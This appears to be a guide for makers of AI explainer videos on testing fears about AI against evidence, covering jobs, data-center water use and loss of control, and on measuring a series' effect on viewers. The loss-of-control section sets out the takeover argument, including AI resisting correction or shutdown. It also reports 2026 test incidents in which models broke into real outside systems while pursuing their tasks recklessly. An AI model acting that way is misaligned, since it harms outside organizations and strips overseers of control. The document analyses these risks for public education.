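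The word "myth" is gone because the fear is about an open question. Only the claim about consciousness follows the handbook's format, appearing once, between a fact and an explanation of the mistake. "Experts agree" was false, so survey figures that show the disagreement replace it. The median and the average appear together because either one alone would favor a side. Calling the estimates informed guesses tells viewers how good the evidence is, which they couldn't learn from the numbers alone.

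"Don't panic!" also had to be cut because it told viewers how to feel. Many viewers will probably find the second version more worrying than the first, which is not a fault when the aim is to inform them. But reactions in the August focus groups suggest that the vivid incident at the start could lead some viewers to overestimate the danger. The words "on a small scale" are there to prevent this, and cutting them to save time would change what the paragraph claims.

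The rewrite is also about three times as long. In a one-minute video, the makers could move the point about consciousness to a separate episode, since viewers can understand the rest without it. Cutting the sentence about the quality of the estimates would save less time and leave viewers thinking that somebody had measured the risk.

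## Testing a fear against the evidence, with three worked examples

A worry such as "AI is taking our jobs" usually contains several claims, some of which may be true and others false. Before testing the worry, the makers of an episode have to separate those claims and decide what would count as an answer. It helps to do this in a fixed order, before looking at the evidence, because people who start there can easily persuade themselves that whatever supports their view is what matters.

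### The procedure

1. State the fear in words its holders would accept. If they would answer "that's not what I'm afraid of," the episode will be about something else.
2. Split it into claims that could be false. Nobody can check whether AI is bad for workers, but economists can check whether unemployment has risen faster in occupations where AI can do much of the work.
3. Decide what evidence would count. For each claim, write down one result that would support it and one that would weaken it.
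4. Find the strongest figure on each side, meaning the one a well-informed supporter would choose, and trace it to its origin. Check its units, the period it covers and the total it belongs to.
5. Give a verdict on each claim, with a date and a level of confidence.
6. Say what would change the verdict.

The makers should state what "high confidence" means. They could say, for example, that they expect nine in ten such verdicts to hold up for at least a year. They can then count how many did.

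### "AI is taking our jobs"

People who say this rarely mean only layoffs. A graduate who has sent out 200 applications without a reply may say it too, although nobody has laid them off. The fear contains at least four claims:

- Companies are laying off large numbers of people because of AI.
- The country has fewer jobs than it would have without AI.
- Young people can't get started in occupations where AI does the beginners' work.
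- Much bigger losses are coming.

Comparing the number of layoffs attributed to AI with the total number of layoffs can test the first claim. The second compares the real economy with an imaginary one that has no AI, so economists have to estimate the difference rather than count it. The third requires comparing young people in occupations that AI could largely take over with young people in other occupations, while the fourth is a forecast.

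The best-known count comes from economists at the bank Goldman Sachs. They found that companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). Employers in the United States made 1.6 million layoffs and discharges in October 2026 alone, according to government figures reported in EdexLive's *US job openings remain largely unchanged at 7.7 million in October* (2026). The monthly average attributed to AI is about 0.3% of that total.

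Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt* (April 2026) also estimates that AI caused a net loss of about 16,000 jobs a month over the previous year. That figure subtracts a gain of about 9,000 a month in occupations where AI makes workers more productive. It probably still overstates the loss, because it doesn't fully include hiring for data center construction or the extra demand from AI-related income. As of June, Goldman's estimate was about 11,000 a month in the industries AI affects.

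| What the figure measures | Jobs a month |
|---|---|
| Layoffs that companies attributed to AI, average since May 2023 | 5,000 |
| Net jobs lost to AI, June 2026 estimate | 11,000 |
| Net jobs lost to AI, April 2026 estimate | 16,000 |
| All U.S. layoffs and discharges, October 2026 | 1,600,000 |

The two net estimates should be compared with net job growth rather than with the last row, because employers laid off 1.6 million people in October but also hired 5.4 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *More jobs are open, but hiring remains sluggish* (2026), employers had added about 86,000 jobs a month so far in 2026, a figure that later revisions lowered. Without AI's drag, growth would have been around 100,000 a month, so AI may have removed between a ninth and a sixth of it. That is noticeable but far from mass unemployment. Goldman estimated that AI had raised the unemployment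 rate by 0.1 percentage point.

#### What companies leave out and what they exaggerate

A company that freezes hiring, or doesn't replace people who leave, has no layoffs to announce. This is one reason the net estimates are higher than the layoff count.

Companies can also exaggerate AI's role in job cuts. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, points out that some appear to be cutting staff to free up cash for AI investments, or because they hired too many people during the pandemic. A chief executive may prefer to tell investors that AI is replacing workers than to admit overhiring. Some of the announced cuts may never happen.

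Employers' answers change when they have to give them on a government form. New York requires employers who file notice of a mass layoff to disclose whether automation contributed to it. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Related Layoffs Test New York's Ability to Track Job Losses* (2026) reports that more than 160 companies, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, filed notices in the first year, and none blamed automation. In public announcements nationwide, employers attributed almost 55,000 job cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2025. At least one of these sets of statements seems incomplete or less than candid.

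A confidential survey gives employers less reason to distort their answers. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed more than 8,000 employers in 11 countries in 2026. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that 11% of the firms using AI had reduced their staff in the past year, compared with 12% of those not using it. Among the AI users that had made cuts, 9% said AI had played an important part. That is about 1% of all AI-using firms (9% of 11%). However, growing firms may adopt AI sooner, which could hide some of the losses.

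American unemployment figures also suggest that AI is not putting large numbers of people out of work. SIEPR divided workers into five groups by how much of their work AI could do. Since 2022, the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed group and 0.85 points in the least exposed. If AI were causing large job losses, the rate should have risen clearly more in the most exposed group.

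#### Workers who were never hired

The best evidence for the fear concerns people at the start of their careers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to track employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to June 2026. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. If both groups had started at 100, the exposed group would now be at 89, which is 19% below the other group's 110.

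News stories about the study report this gap as 19%. About half of it comes from growth in other occupations, so the figure does not mean that one in five young workers is out of a job because of AI. The gap arose mainly because companies hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, so a count of layoffs would miss most of it. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Whether AI caused the gap is less certain. SIEPR cites two papers that found hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. The gap also remains when they leave out technology firms. Interest rates may explain how the decline began better than why it continued. But Brynjolfsson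 and colleagues also report that the gap shrinks when they account for education, and that it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

Newcomers are struggling in many fields. The Los Angeles Times article describes a "low-fire, low-hire" labor market, in which most people with jobs are secure but those without one have trouble finding work. A general hiring slump can't by itself explain why young people in exposed occupations have done worse than other young people, but it does make a graduate's failed job search weak evidence about AI.

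#### Forecasts and a verdict

Goldman forecasts that AI will displace about 9% of American workers, or some 15 million people, over ten years, according to IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026). Spread evenly, that would be 125,000 a month, 25 times the current rate of layoffs attributed to AI. Many of these people would find other work rather than remain permanently unemployed.

Today's low numbers can't refute this forecast. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman economist Joseph Briggs's finding that companies have historically waited for downturns to make automation layoffs. The American economy was growing strongly in the third quarter of 2026, so the forecast may not have been tested yet.

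An episode could put its verdict like this:

> As of December 2026, AI has not caused mass layoffs in the United States (high confidence). It has probably slowed job growth a little (moderate confidence). It has probably also made it harder for people in their early twenties to start out in fields such as software and customer service, but nobody knows how much of their difficulty is due to AI (moderate confidence). Nobody knows whether much bigger losses are coming.

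The first part would have to change if unemployment rose clearly faster in the most exposed occupations. The third would become less likely if the gap for young workers closed while companies kept using more AI. Some new evidence will come from California. National Law Review's *California Amends Cal/WARN Act to Require AI and Automation Disclosures* (2026) explains that from January 2027, employers there must report how many job cuts in a mass layoff are substantially due to AI and what kind of technology is involved. The state will publish a summary every quarter, though New York's experience suggests that a low count could be misleading.

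### "Data centers are using up our water and raising our bills"

"Our" here could refer to the whole country or to one community, so an episode needs separate conclusions about the nation's water, a community's water, and electricity bills. It can't use a national total to judge whether a town's wells will run dry, or one dry well to show that data centers are draining the country.

The most useful national figure comes from Andy Masley, a writer who argues that people greatly exaggerate AI's water use. Willison (2025) quotes Masley's estimate that all American data centers used 200 to 250 million gallons of fresh water a day in 2023, while the country consumed about 132 billion gallons a day. That is less than 0.2%, and most of it supported the internet in general, not AI. The figure is three years old, and companies have built many data centers since. But even if data centers' water use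 had grown fivefold while all other use stayed the same, it would still be only about 1% of the total.

#### A thousandfold error

The local question is harder, as a mistake in *Empire of AI*, a 2025 book by the journalist Karen Hao, illustrates. Hao described a data center that Google had proposed in Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people near Santiago, Chile. The book stated that it could use more than a thousand times as much water as the entire population. Hao's calculation went as follows:

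- Google's filing allowed for 169 liters a second, which is 5,329,584,000 liters a year.
- A government document put the residents' use in 2019 at 5,097,946 liters.
- The first number divided by the second is 1,045.

Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, checked the second number by converting it to daily use per person. Dividing 5,097,946 liters by 88,000 people and 365 days gives 0.16 liters a day, which is less than a glass of water to cover all drinking, cooking and washing. Masley suspected that someone had confused liters with cubic meters (a cubic meter is 1,000 liters).

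Hao and a Chilean collaborator confirmed the error, which was in the government document. In a published correction, Hao (2025) thanked Masley and accepted responsibility for not checking whether the number made sense. With the right unit, each resident used about 159 liters a day, and the ratio fell from 1,045 to 1.045. In the corrected sentence, Hao writes that the data center could use more water than the whole population of Cerrillos.

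Masley had originally accused Hao of being wrong by a factor of 4,500, but the correction confirms only a factor of 1,000. The remaining factor of 4.5 depends on how much of its water allowance the data center would have used. Masley assumed a little over a fifth, because a Google site in Oregon with a similar permit used about 20%. Hao declined to reduce the permitted amount, arguing that researchers haven't agreed on how much to reduce it by and that companies can ask for more water later. Amazon, for example, asked to raise the limit for three data centers in Spain by 48%. One site is weak evidence for Masley's assumption, though using the permitted maximum may overstate how much water the data center would have used.

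Hao compared the data center with the residents of Cerrillos, while Masley compared it with the water system that serves Cerrillos and its neighbors, about 650,000 people in all.

| Water used by the data center | Share of what Cerrillos residents use | Share of what the whole system supplies |
|---|---|---|
| All of its allowance | 105% | 10% |
| One-fifth of its allowance | 21% | 2% |

Masley's own figure for the bottom right-hand cell is 3%, after some rounding up. All four percentages are defensible, and an episode that gave only one of them would mislead. The right-hand column is the better guide to whether taps might run dry, if the data center draws on the shared system. Even in that column, 10% could be a serious demand in a country that had been in drought for nine years.

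#### Water taken and water lost

Hao made a second correction, to a global projection. The book had stated that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. The number came from a University of California, Riverside, study that projected withdrawal, which is all the water people take from a river or other source. Consumption is the part that doesn't go back, mostly because it evaporates. Power plants withdraw a great deal of water for cooling and return most of it.

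The study projected withdrawals of 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic meters and consumption of 0.38 to 0.60 billion, so only about 9% of the water withdrawn would be lost. Hao replaced "consume" with "use," which is accurate, but many readers will probably still picture water that is gone for good, so an explainer should give both numbers.

#### Electricity bills

None of these figures bears on electricity bills. Masley also disputes the fear about bills in *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), a podcast episode with Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment. A data center can raise or lower bills, as an example with invented numbers shows.

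Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on power plants and lines and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so customers pay an average of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A new data center then buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

- If serving it costs the utility an extra $100 million a year, the average price falls to $1.1 billion ÷ 12 billion, or 9.2 cents.
- If serving it costs an extra $400 million, the average price rises to $1.4 billion ÷ 12 billion, or 11.7 cents.

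Regulators can also require the data center to pay the extra cost, in which case other customers' bills needn't rise. Bills go up for other reasons, such as fuel prices and storm damage, so a higher bill after a data center opens is weak evidence that the data center caused the increase. Better evidence would be the utility's filings, which should show what the new equipment costs and who pays for it, or a comparison of price rises in similar areas with and without new data centers.

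> As of December 2026, data centers are not using up the country's water (high confidence). A large one could take a significant share of a town's supply, depending on the town (high confidence). Data centers can raise electricity bills where other customers pay for the new power plants and lines. Whether that is happening to you depends on your utility (moderate confidence).

A new national count well above 1% would change the first verdict. Meter readings from individual data centers would be the most useful new evidence for the second, and would replace arguments about permits.

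### "AI will escape human control"

Humanity has never permanently lost control to AI, so nobody can estimate the risk from past cases, as insurers do with records of millions of car crashes. An episode can still examine the argument for the fear, look at smaller failures that have happened, and report what experts think and why they disagree.

#### The argument step by step

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the reasoning roughly as follows:

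1. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want an AI to do. King Midas had this problem when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then couldn't eat.
2. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to keep running and to acquire resources, since it can't achieve the goal otherwise. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.
3. An AI that can improve itself may become far more intelligent than people in a short time.
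4. When people notice that the AI is doing the wrong thing and try to correct it or switch it off, it resists.
5. Because it is so much more capable than they are, they can't regain control.

Swoboda and colleagues distinguish the danger of losing control of AI from the danger that people will use it to make biological or chemical weapons. Evidence about the weapons risk can't settle whether people will lose control of AI.

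Breaking the argument into steps helps explain why intelligent people reach such different conclusions, because moderate disagreements about each step can produce a large disagreement about the outcome. If someone gives each of five steps an 80% chance, assuming the previous ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 33%. At 50% for each step, the result is 3%, and at 95% it is 77%.

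This arithmetic is useful for comparing opinions but can't measure the risk. A skeptic can make the answer smaller by dividing the argument into more steps, unless people raise their estimate for each step to compensate. There may also be other routes to the same outcome. For instance, step 3 isn't necessary, because human engineers could build a far more capable AI even if the AI didn't improve itself.

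#### What the incidents of 2026 add

In 2026, several leading AI companies disclosed or confirmed that their models had entered other organizations' real computer systems during tests. In the cases Anthropic reviewed, the models were taking part in security exercises that a configuration mistake had connected to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted signs that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

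These incidents support step 1, because the models did things their developers had not intended. They are much weaker evidence for step 4, since persisting with a task is different from resisting correction. They provide little evidence about step 5, whether an AI could become so capable that nobody could stop it.

They also can't establish a rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many tests ran without trouble or how many incidents went unnoticed. The models were being tested on hacking, so their behavior may not be typical of everyday use.

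#### Why experts disagree

The 2023 survey of AI researchers shows that experts disagree about the risk but doesn't explain why. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning to find out. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field notes that one prominent researcher, Roman Yampolskiy, puts it at 99%, while another, Yann LeCun, considers it effectively zero.

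Field found two clusters of belief. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people control. They tended to think that future AI will have no goals of its own, that people can always switch it off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. The rest saw advanced AI as more like an agent, and tended to expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself. The two groups mainly disagree about steps 2 and 4 of the argument above.

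They agree more about what to do. Although 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, because a risk can be overstated and still deserve attention.

The experts who were least worried also knew least about research on AI safety. Of all the experts, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Field took this to mean that explaining the basic concepts would be a good place to start. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so their worry could explain their knowledge.

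The sample also limits the conclusions the survey can support. Field emailed 1,090 people and only about 10% responded, and people with strong views may have been more likely to respond. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and Field reached most of them through a fellowship on AI safety. The survey is better evidence about which beliefs go together than about how many experts hold them.

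#### The best objection

Some people object that warnings about extinction distract from present harms. Even if they are right, the danger could still be real, because the objection is only about the effects of talking about it. Swoboda and colleagues also find several of the objection's assumptions unsupported. For example, they see no evidence that such warnings caused the surge of investment in AI, for which ChatGPT is a simpler explanation.

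A more relevant objection is that people will have many chances to notice a problem and step in before it becomes a catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, and it challenges steps 4 and 5. The incidents of 2026 are evidence both for and against it, because people did find out what the models had done, but in some cases only after the models had broken into real systems.

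#### A useful "unknown"

> As of December 2026, nobody knows whether AI will permanently escape human control. Smaller failures have already happened, so AI does not always do what its developers intend (high confidence). Nobody has shown that today's AI could resist a determined effort to stop it, but nobody knows how to guarantee that much more capable AI could not. Experts' estimates of the risk range from almost zero to almost certain, and half of those in a 2023 survey put it at 5% or less.

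Viewers learn more from this verdict than they would from "nobody knows." Those who thought that scientists had dismissed the danger, or had agreed that it would end the world, will learn that neither is true. The verdict also shows which parts of the argument have evidence behind them.

People can still make decisions when the probability of a harm is unknown, and "unknown" doesn't mean 50%. If a safety test is a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent, it may be worth running whether the risk is 1% or 20%. Stopping all AI development would mean giving up far more, so the difference between 1% and 20% could matter a great deal for that decision.

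The verdict should also include the evidence that would change it. There would be more reason to worry if an AI repeatedly resisted correction in ordinary use, outside tests designed to provoke it. A reliable way to check what an AI is aiming at would reduce the worry, as would a long record of increasingly capable models accepting correction.

### Four common failures

#### Outdated evidence

In October 2026, employers attributed 1,265 announced job cuts to AI, the lowest number of the year in the monthly count kept by the employment consultants Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The next count, published on December 3, was 20,992, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). Someone writing an episode in November, with only the October figure, could have wrongly concluded that the wave of AI layoffs was over.

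A yearly average would have been a safer basis for the episode than a single month's figure, because a few large companies can make a monthly figure jump. The makers should also recheck every figure just before they publish. This matters even more for claims about what AI can do, which can change after the script is written and before the episode is released.

#### A weakened version of the fear

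An entertaining episode about the Chilean data center could easily reach the wrong conclusion. The presenter could pour 0.16 liters of water into a glass, explain that nobody can live on that, and reveal the mistake with the units. All of that would be accurate, but it would be inaccurate to then announce that the fear about water is a myth.

But even by Hao's corrected figure, the data center is permitted to use slightly more water than all the residents of Cerrillos, so their worry doesn't depend on the claim that it would use a thousand times as much. The episode would have corrected a mistake in a book without answering the residents' question. The first step of the procedure should prevent this, if the makers ask someone who holds the fear whether the episode has addressed it.

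#### A missing denominator

Challenger's figures for the first 11 months of 2026 include 142,393 job cuts attributed to AI. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) puts that at 21% of all cuts. Many readers will take this to mean that one in five Americans who lost their jobs lost them to AI.

The 21% is a share of the cuts that employers publicly announced, which averaged about 62,000 a month through October. Most layoffs are never announced. The roughly 13,000 monthly cuts attributed to AI are about 0.8% of the 1.6 million total layoffs and discharges in a month like October. A writer who cites the 21% without saying that it covers only announced cuts makes AI's share of all layoffs look about 26 times as large.

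#### Treating a lack of proof as safety

The claim that there is no evidence AI could permanently escape human control should reassure us only to the extent that we would expect evidence by now if the danger were real.

Suppose someone thinks a danger is as likely to be real as not. They run a test that would detect a real danger nine times in ten and never gives a false alarm, and it finds nothing. In 100 cases with those starting odds, the danger would be real in 50, and the test would miss it in 5 of those. It would also find nothing in the 50 cases without a danger. The danger is therefore real in 5 of the 55 cases where the test finds nothing, so the chance that it is real has fallen from 50% to about 9%.

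If the test detected a real danger only one time in ten, it would miss 45 of the 50, and the chance would fall only to 45 ÷ 95, or about 47%. Checking for past catastrophes is closer to this weaker test. For most of AI's history, no system was capable enough to escape anyone's control, so the record would look much the same whether or not far more capable systems will be dangerous.

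## Measuring what a series did to its audience

An explainer series can leave its viewers much better informed without changing their average level of worry. Makers who measure only whether worry fell would conclude that it had failed.

### Calibration as the measure of success

Take a hypothetical data center that uses 10% of its town's water, according to meter readings. Ana thinks it uses 18% and Ben thinks it uses 2%. Both then watch an episode about the data center's water use.

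| | Belief before | Belief after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 18% | 11% | 8 points | 1 point |
| Ben | 2% | 9% | 8 points | 1 point |
| Average | 10% | 10% | 8 points | 1 point |

Ana now has reason to worry less and Ben has reason to worry more. Their average belief hasn't moved, but their average error has fallen from 8 points to 1, so they are much better calibrated. An episode that convinced them both that the data center used no water would score better on a measure of reduced worry, but would raise their average error to 10 points.

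A test of calibration has to include well-founded fears as well as exaggerated ones. If every question were about an exaggerated fear, viewers who had learned to dismiss every fear would get full marks. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in their study of fake news, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, by giving people equal numbers of real and fabricated items to judge.

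Some fears, such as the fear that AI will escape human control, have no established probability, so researchers can't mark a viewer's estimate of 5% right and 20% wrong. They can ask viewers about what is known, such as whether experts agree and whether smaller failures have already happened. A viewer who becomes certain that the feared outcome will or won't happen has moved further from the evidence.

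It is still worth asking how worried people feel, because the makers will want to know if an episode distressed its viewers.

Viewers' reports of how much they learned are a poor substitute for a quiz. *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared an essay, a chatbot conversation and a text-based game that each presented the same five facts about recycling or public transit. Game players reported learning less than essay readers did, but scored higher on a quiz 24 hours later. The time people spent and the amount they typed were more closely related to how the experience felt than to what they learned, so a video's watch time may be a poor measure of learning.

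People can also feel informed by false claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with an AI or a human trying to persuade them. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

### Asking people whether they changed

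In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson reported that 79% of 100 people became more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI after spending about three minutes on a short text and two questions. Each person read one of four texts, such as a summary of experts' warnings or a story about humans gradually losing control. Wilson had no control group and did not ask how concerned people were beforehand.

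The 79% comes from a question that began "Has this reading impacted your concern." The five possible answers were "less concerned," "no change," and three degrees of "more concerned," so someone answering at random would have reported a rise 60% of the time. Twenty of the participants were friends and family, who had heard Wilson talk about AI risks for months.

Wilson also called the effect on concern moderate, based on an effect size of 0.228. But that statistic measures how much the results for the four texts differed from each other, not how much reading any of them changed people's concern. The differences could easily be due to chance.

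Even with better answer options, the question would be unreliable. Graham and Coppock (2021) showed in *Asking About Attitude Change* that people who are asked how their opinion changed often report their current opinion instead. Someone who was already very worried about AI may tick "much more concerned" because it is the closest option to "very worried".

In one test, Graham and Coppock had people read about a little-known Republican state legislator whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. When asked directly, 87% of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support him, while most Republicans said it made no difference. Graham and Coppock also ran an experiment in which a random half of another group read the same description without the accusation. Contrary to those answers, the accusation lowered Republicans' support by 2 points on a seven-point scale and left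 Democrats' support almost unchanged.

Graham and Coppock recommend asking two questions instead. People first give their present opinion, then say what it would have been if they had not known the information. In 20 comparisons with experiments, the direct question gave a result in the wrong direction 12 times, and the two-question version 3 times. *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)*, a later correction notice, leaves those counts unchanged. SurveyMonkey found a similar gap when it asked about COVID after a new variant appeared. When asked directly, 39% said they had become more concerned, compared with 17% using the two questions.

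Series makers who can't run an experiment could use this method, but people's guesses about what they would otherwise have thought are often wrong. In the legislator example, the two questions measured only about half of the fall in Republicans' support.

### Designing a sound test

Surveying people before and after, as Kestin and Soares did at Harvard, avoids relying on their memory of what they used to think. Isolating the effect of a series still requires random assignment and a control group.

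Before assigning participants to groups, researchers should find out who would have chosen to watch the series. They could show everyone short descriptions of several series, on subjects such as gardening, personal finance and AI, and ask which one they would watch. People who pick the AI series are the audience it will mostly reach, and they may already be unusually anxious or well informed. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that their participants had all signed up for online surveys, and that people who wouldn't choose to have the conversations in the study might respond differently.

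The researchers then randomly assign people to the series or to something of similar length on another subject. Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, used this design with 375 people who believed myths about psychology, such as the idea that we use only 10% of our brain. One group discussed their strongest myth with an AI that argued against it. The control group talked to an AI about a neutral subject, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats, so the novelty of chatting with an AI could not explain a difference between these two groups. A third group read a textbook-style passage against their myth. The makers of a video series could include a group that reads a one-page summary, to find out whether the videos are worth their cost.

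Researchers should preregister the study by publishing their questions, main outcome and analysis plan before they collect data. A test of calibration also needs an answer key written in advance, preferably by experts who had no part in the series. If the makers wrote the key, viewers who had absorbed the makers' mistakes would score well.

Viewers may recognize a sentence from an episode without understanding it. *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos* (2026) describes a way to check. The researchers wrote two differently worded questions about each of ten false claims. To test learning, they used the wording that each participant had not yet seen, and compared the answers with those of people who had watched no video. They questioned participants again two and three weeks later.

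### How many people a test needs

Smaller effects take more people to detect. Each group needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ d² people, where s is the standard deviation of their answers and d is the difference the researchers want to detect. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

For a difference of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 4, with an assumed standard deviation of 0.9:

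- (1.96 + 0.84)² is 7.84, and twice that is 15.68
- 15.68 × 0.9² is 12.7
- 12.7 ÷ 0.14² is 648

The study needs about 650 people in each group. Because the sample-size formula squares the difference, detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many people.

| People per group | Smallest difference a study can detect with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.25 |
| 650 | 0.14 |
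| 2,600 | 0.07 |

A report of "no effect," such as the one by Travis M. on longer descriptions of AI's dangers, doesn't rule out a small effect. With about 200 people per group, as in that survey, and a standard deviation of 0.9, a study would miss a real rise of 0.14 about two times in three.

Small studies can mislead in the other direction too. With 200 people per group, only an estimate of about 0.18 or more is statistically significant. If the true rise is 0.14, any study of this size that detects it will exaggerate it. Studies that find a significant effect are more likely to be published and reported than those that don't, so readers may overestimate a text's effect.

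To show that a series has no important effect, researchers must decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then check that the confidence interval excludes it. If a change of 0.1 would matter, an interval from −0.05 to 0.06 rules it out, while one from −0.04 to 0.32 does not. A finding of no effect is also more convincing if the study includes a text expected to have an effect, such as the articles about catastrophe that Hou and colleagues used.

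Asking people the same question before and after a series makes a study more precise, because it removes much of the variation that already existed between them. The number of people needed is multiplied by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between their first and second answers. Annenberg found a correlation of 0.64 between interviews four months apart, which would reduce the number needed from 650 people per group to about 380.

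Other parts of a sound design need more people. If a quarter of participants will drop out before the follow-up, researchers must start with about 870 per group to finish with 650. If only one person in five would choose to watch the series, researchers would have to recruit 3,250 per group to include 650 likely viewers. It is cheaper to screen people first and invite only those who would watch.

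### How long effects last

Many researchers question people minutes after they read or watch something, when any effect is likely to be near its largest. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to people they had tried to persuade 5 to 10 months earlier, and 2,782 of them rated their opinions again. On a 100-point scale, the effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a human had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4. The remaining 0.4 points could be due to chance.

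More of the effect remains after shorter periods. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36% to 42% of a conversation's immediate effect was still present after a month. The conversations were one-to-one and lasted about nine minutes, and the AI could answer each person's objections. A video can't do that, so its initial effect may well be smaller.

Corrections of factual mistakes sometimes last longer than changes of political opinion. In Corbett and Tangen's experiment, the AI conversation reduced belief in myths more than the textbook passage did, and its advantage remained after 10 days. By two months the two formats were about equally effective, and both groups still believed their myths less than the control group did. A series maker who had measured only the immediate effect would have overestimated the advantage of the AI conversation, the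 more expensive format.

Other corrections faded sooner. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which fact-checks still had a detectable effect after two weeks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom, while the effects of COVID-19 fact-checks in the United States, Great Britain and Canada disappeared within weeks. The COVID-19 corrections may have faded sooner because people kept hearing new claims about COVID-19, whereas few people promote the myth about the brain. If so, corrections about AI may also fade quickly, because AI is constantly in the news.

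Teaching people to judge new claims for themselves is harder than correcting a particular belief. In the month-long study by Rani and colleagues, 67 people discussed news items with a chatbot that helped them tell real from fake. They were 21% more accurate with its help, but by the fourth week they were 15.3% worse at judging new items alone than at the start. They may have come to rely on the chatbot, but everyone in the study used it, so boredom or fatigue could also explain the decline. In India, an hour of in-person training in media literacy did not measurably improve people's ability to identify misinformation.

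None of these studies followed the audience of an AI explainer series. One advantage of a series over a single text is that later episodes can repeat the main points of earlier ones. Corbett and Tangen recommend such spaced reinforcement, though they did not test it. The makers of a series could test it by giving half of their participants a short reminder after two weeks, then questioning everyone at two months.

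The right answers may change between an episode and a late follow-up. A viewer who correctly remembers October's figure for AI layoffs could be wrong by December. Researchers should therefore score the follow-up twice, once against the episode's content and once against the latest evidence.

### Demand effects, drop-out and multiple outcomes

Participants often guess what a study is about and give the answer they think the researchers want, which is called a demand effect. Someone who has just watched an episode on exaggerated fears about water knows what the makers hope to hear. Researchers can reduce the problem by mixing the important questions with unrelated ones, and by sending the follow-up weeks later without mentioning the series.

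Hackenburg and colleagues argue that politeness toward researchers is unlikely to explain an effect that lasts for months. That is reasonable, but an effect that disappears may still have been real, since people also forget what they have learned.

Drop-out can reverse a study's result. Suppose 100 people watch a frightening episode, and then 80 rate their worry at 5 out of 10 and the other 20 at 9. Their average is 5.8, compared with 5.5 in the control group, so the episode has raised worry. If the 20 most worried viewers skip the follow-up because the subject upsets them, the average among the rest is 5.0, and the episode appears to have calmed its viewers.

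Researchers should report how many people dropped out of each group and what those people were like at the start. Equal numbers are reassuring but not conclusive, because anxious people might leave one group and bored people the other. Hackenburg and colleagues found similar return rates among people who had talked to an AI and people who had talked to a human. They also recalculated the AI's advantage under different assumptions about the people who didn't return, and the advantage remained.

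Testing many outcomes also raises the risk of a false alarm. If a series has no effect and researchers test 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, they should expect one false alarm on average. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Makers who publish only the outcome that appeared to improve could present chance as success. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared 318 estimates of individual human persuaders' effects with the AI's, 3 were significantly higher. Chance alone would be expected to produce about 16, so they rightly did not conclude that those three people were more persuasive than the AI.

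The simplest protection is to name one main outcome in advance. For the others, researchers can use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results they report. With five outcomes, they compare the smallest p-value with 0.01, the next smallest with 0.02, and so on up to 0.05. They find the last p-value that is no higher than its limit, and count that result and every one before it as significant. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.018, 0.035, 0.045 and 0.60, only the first two results are significant, although four are below the usual 0.05.

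### Questions for judging a finished series

Most people who have to judge a series can't run an experiment, but they can watch a few episodes and ask:

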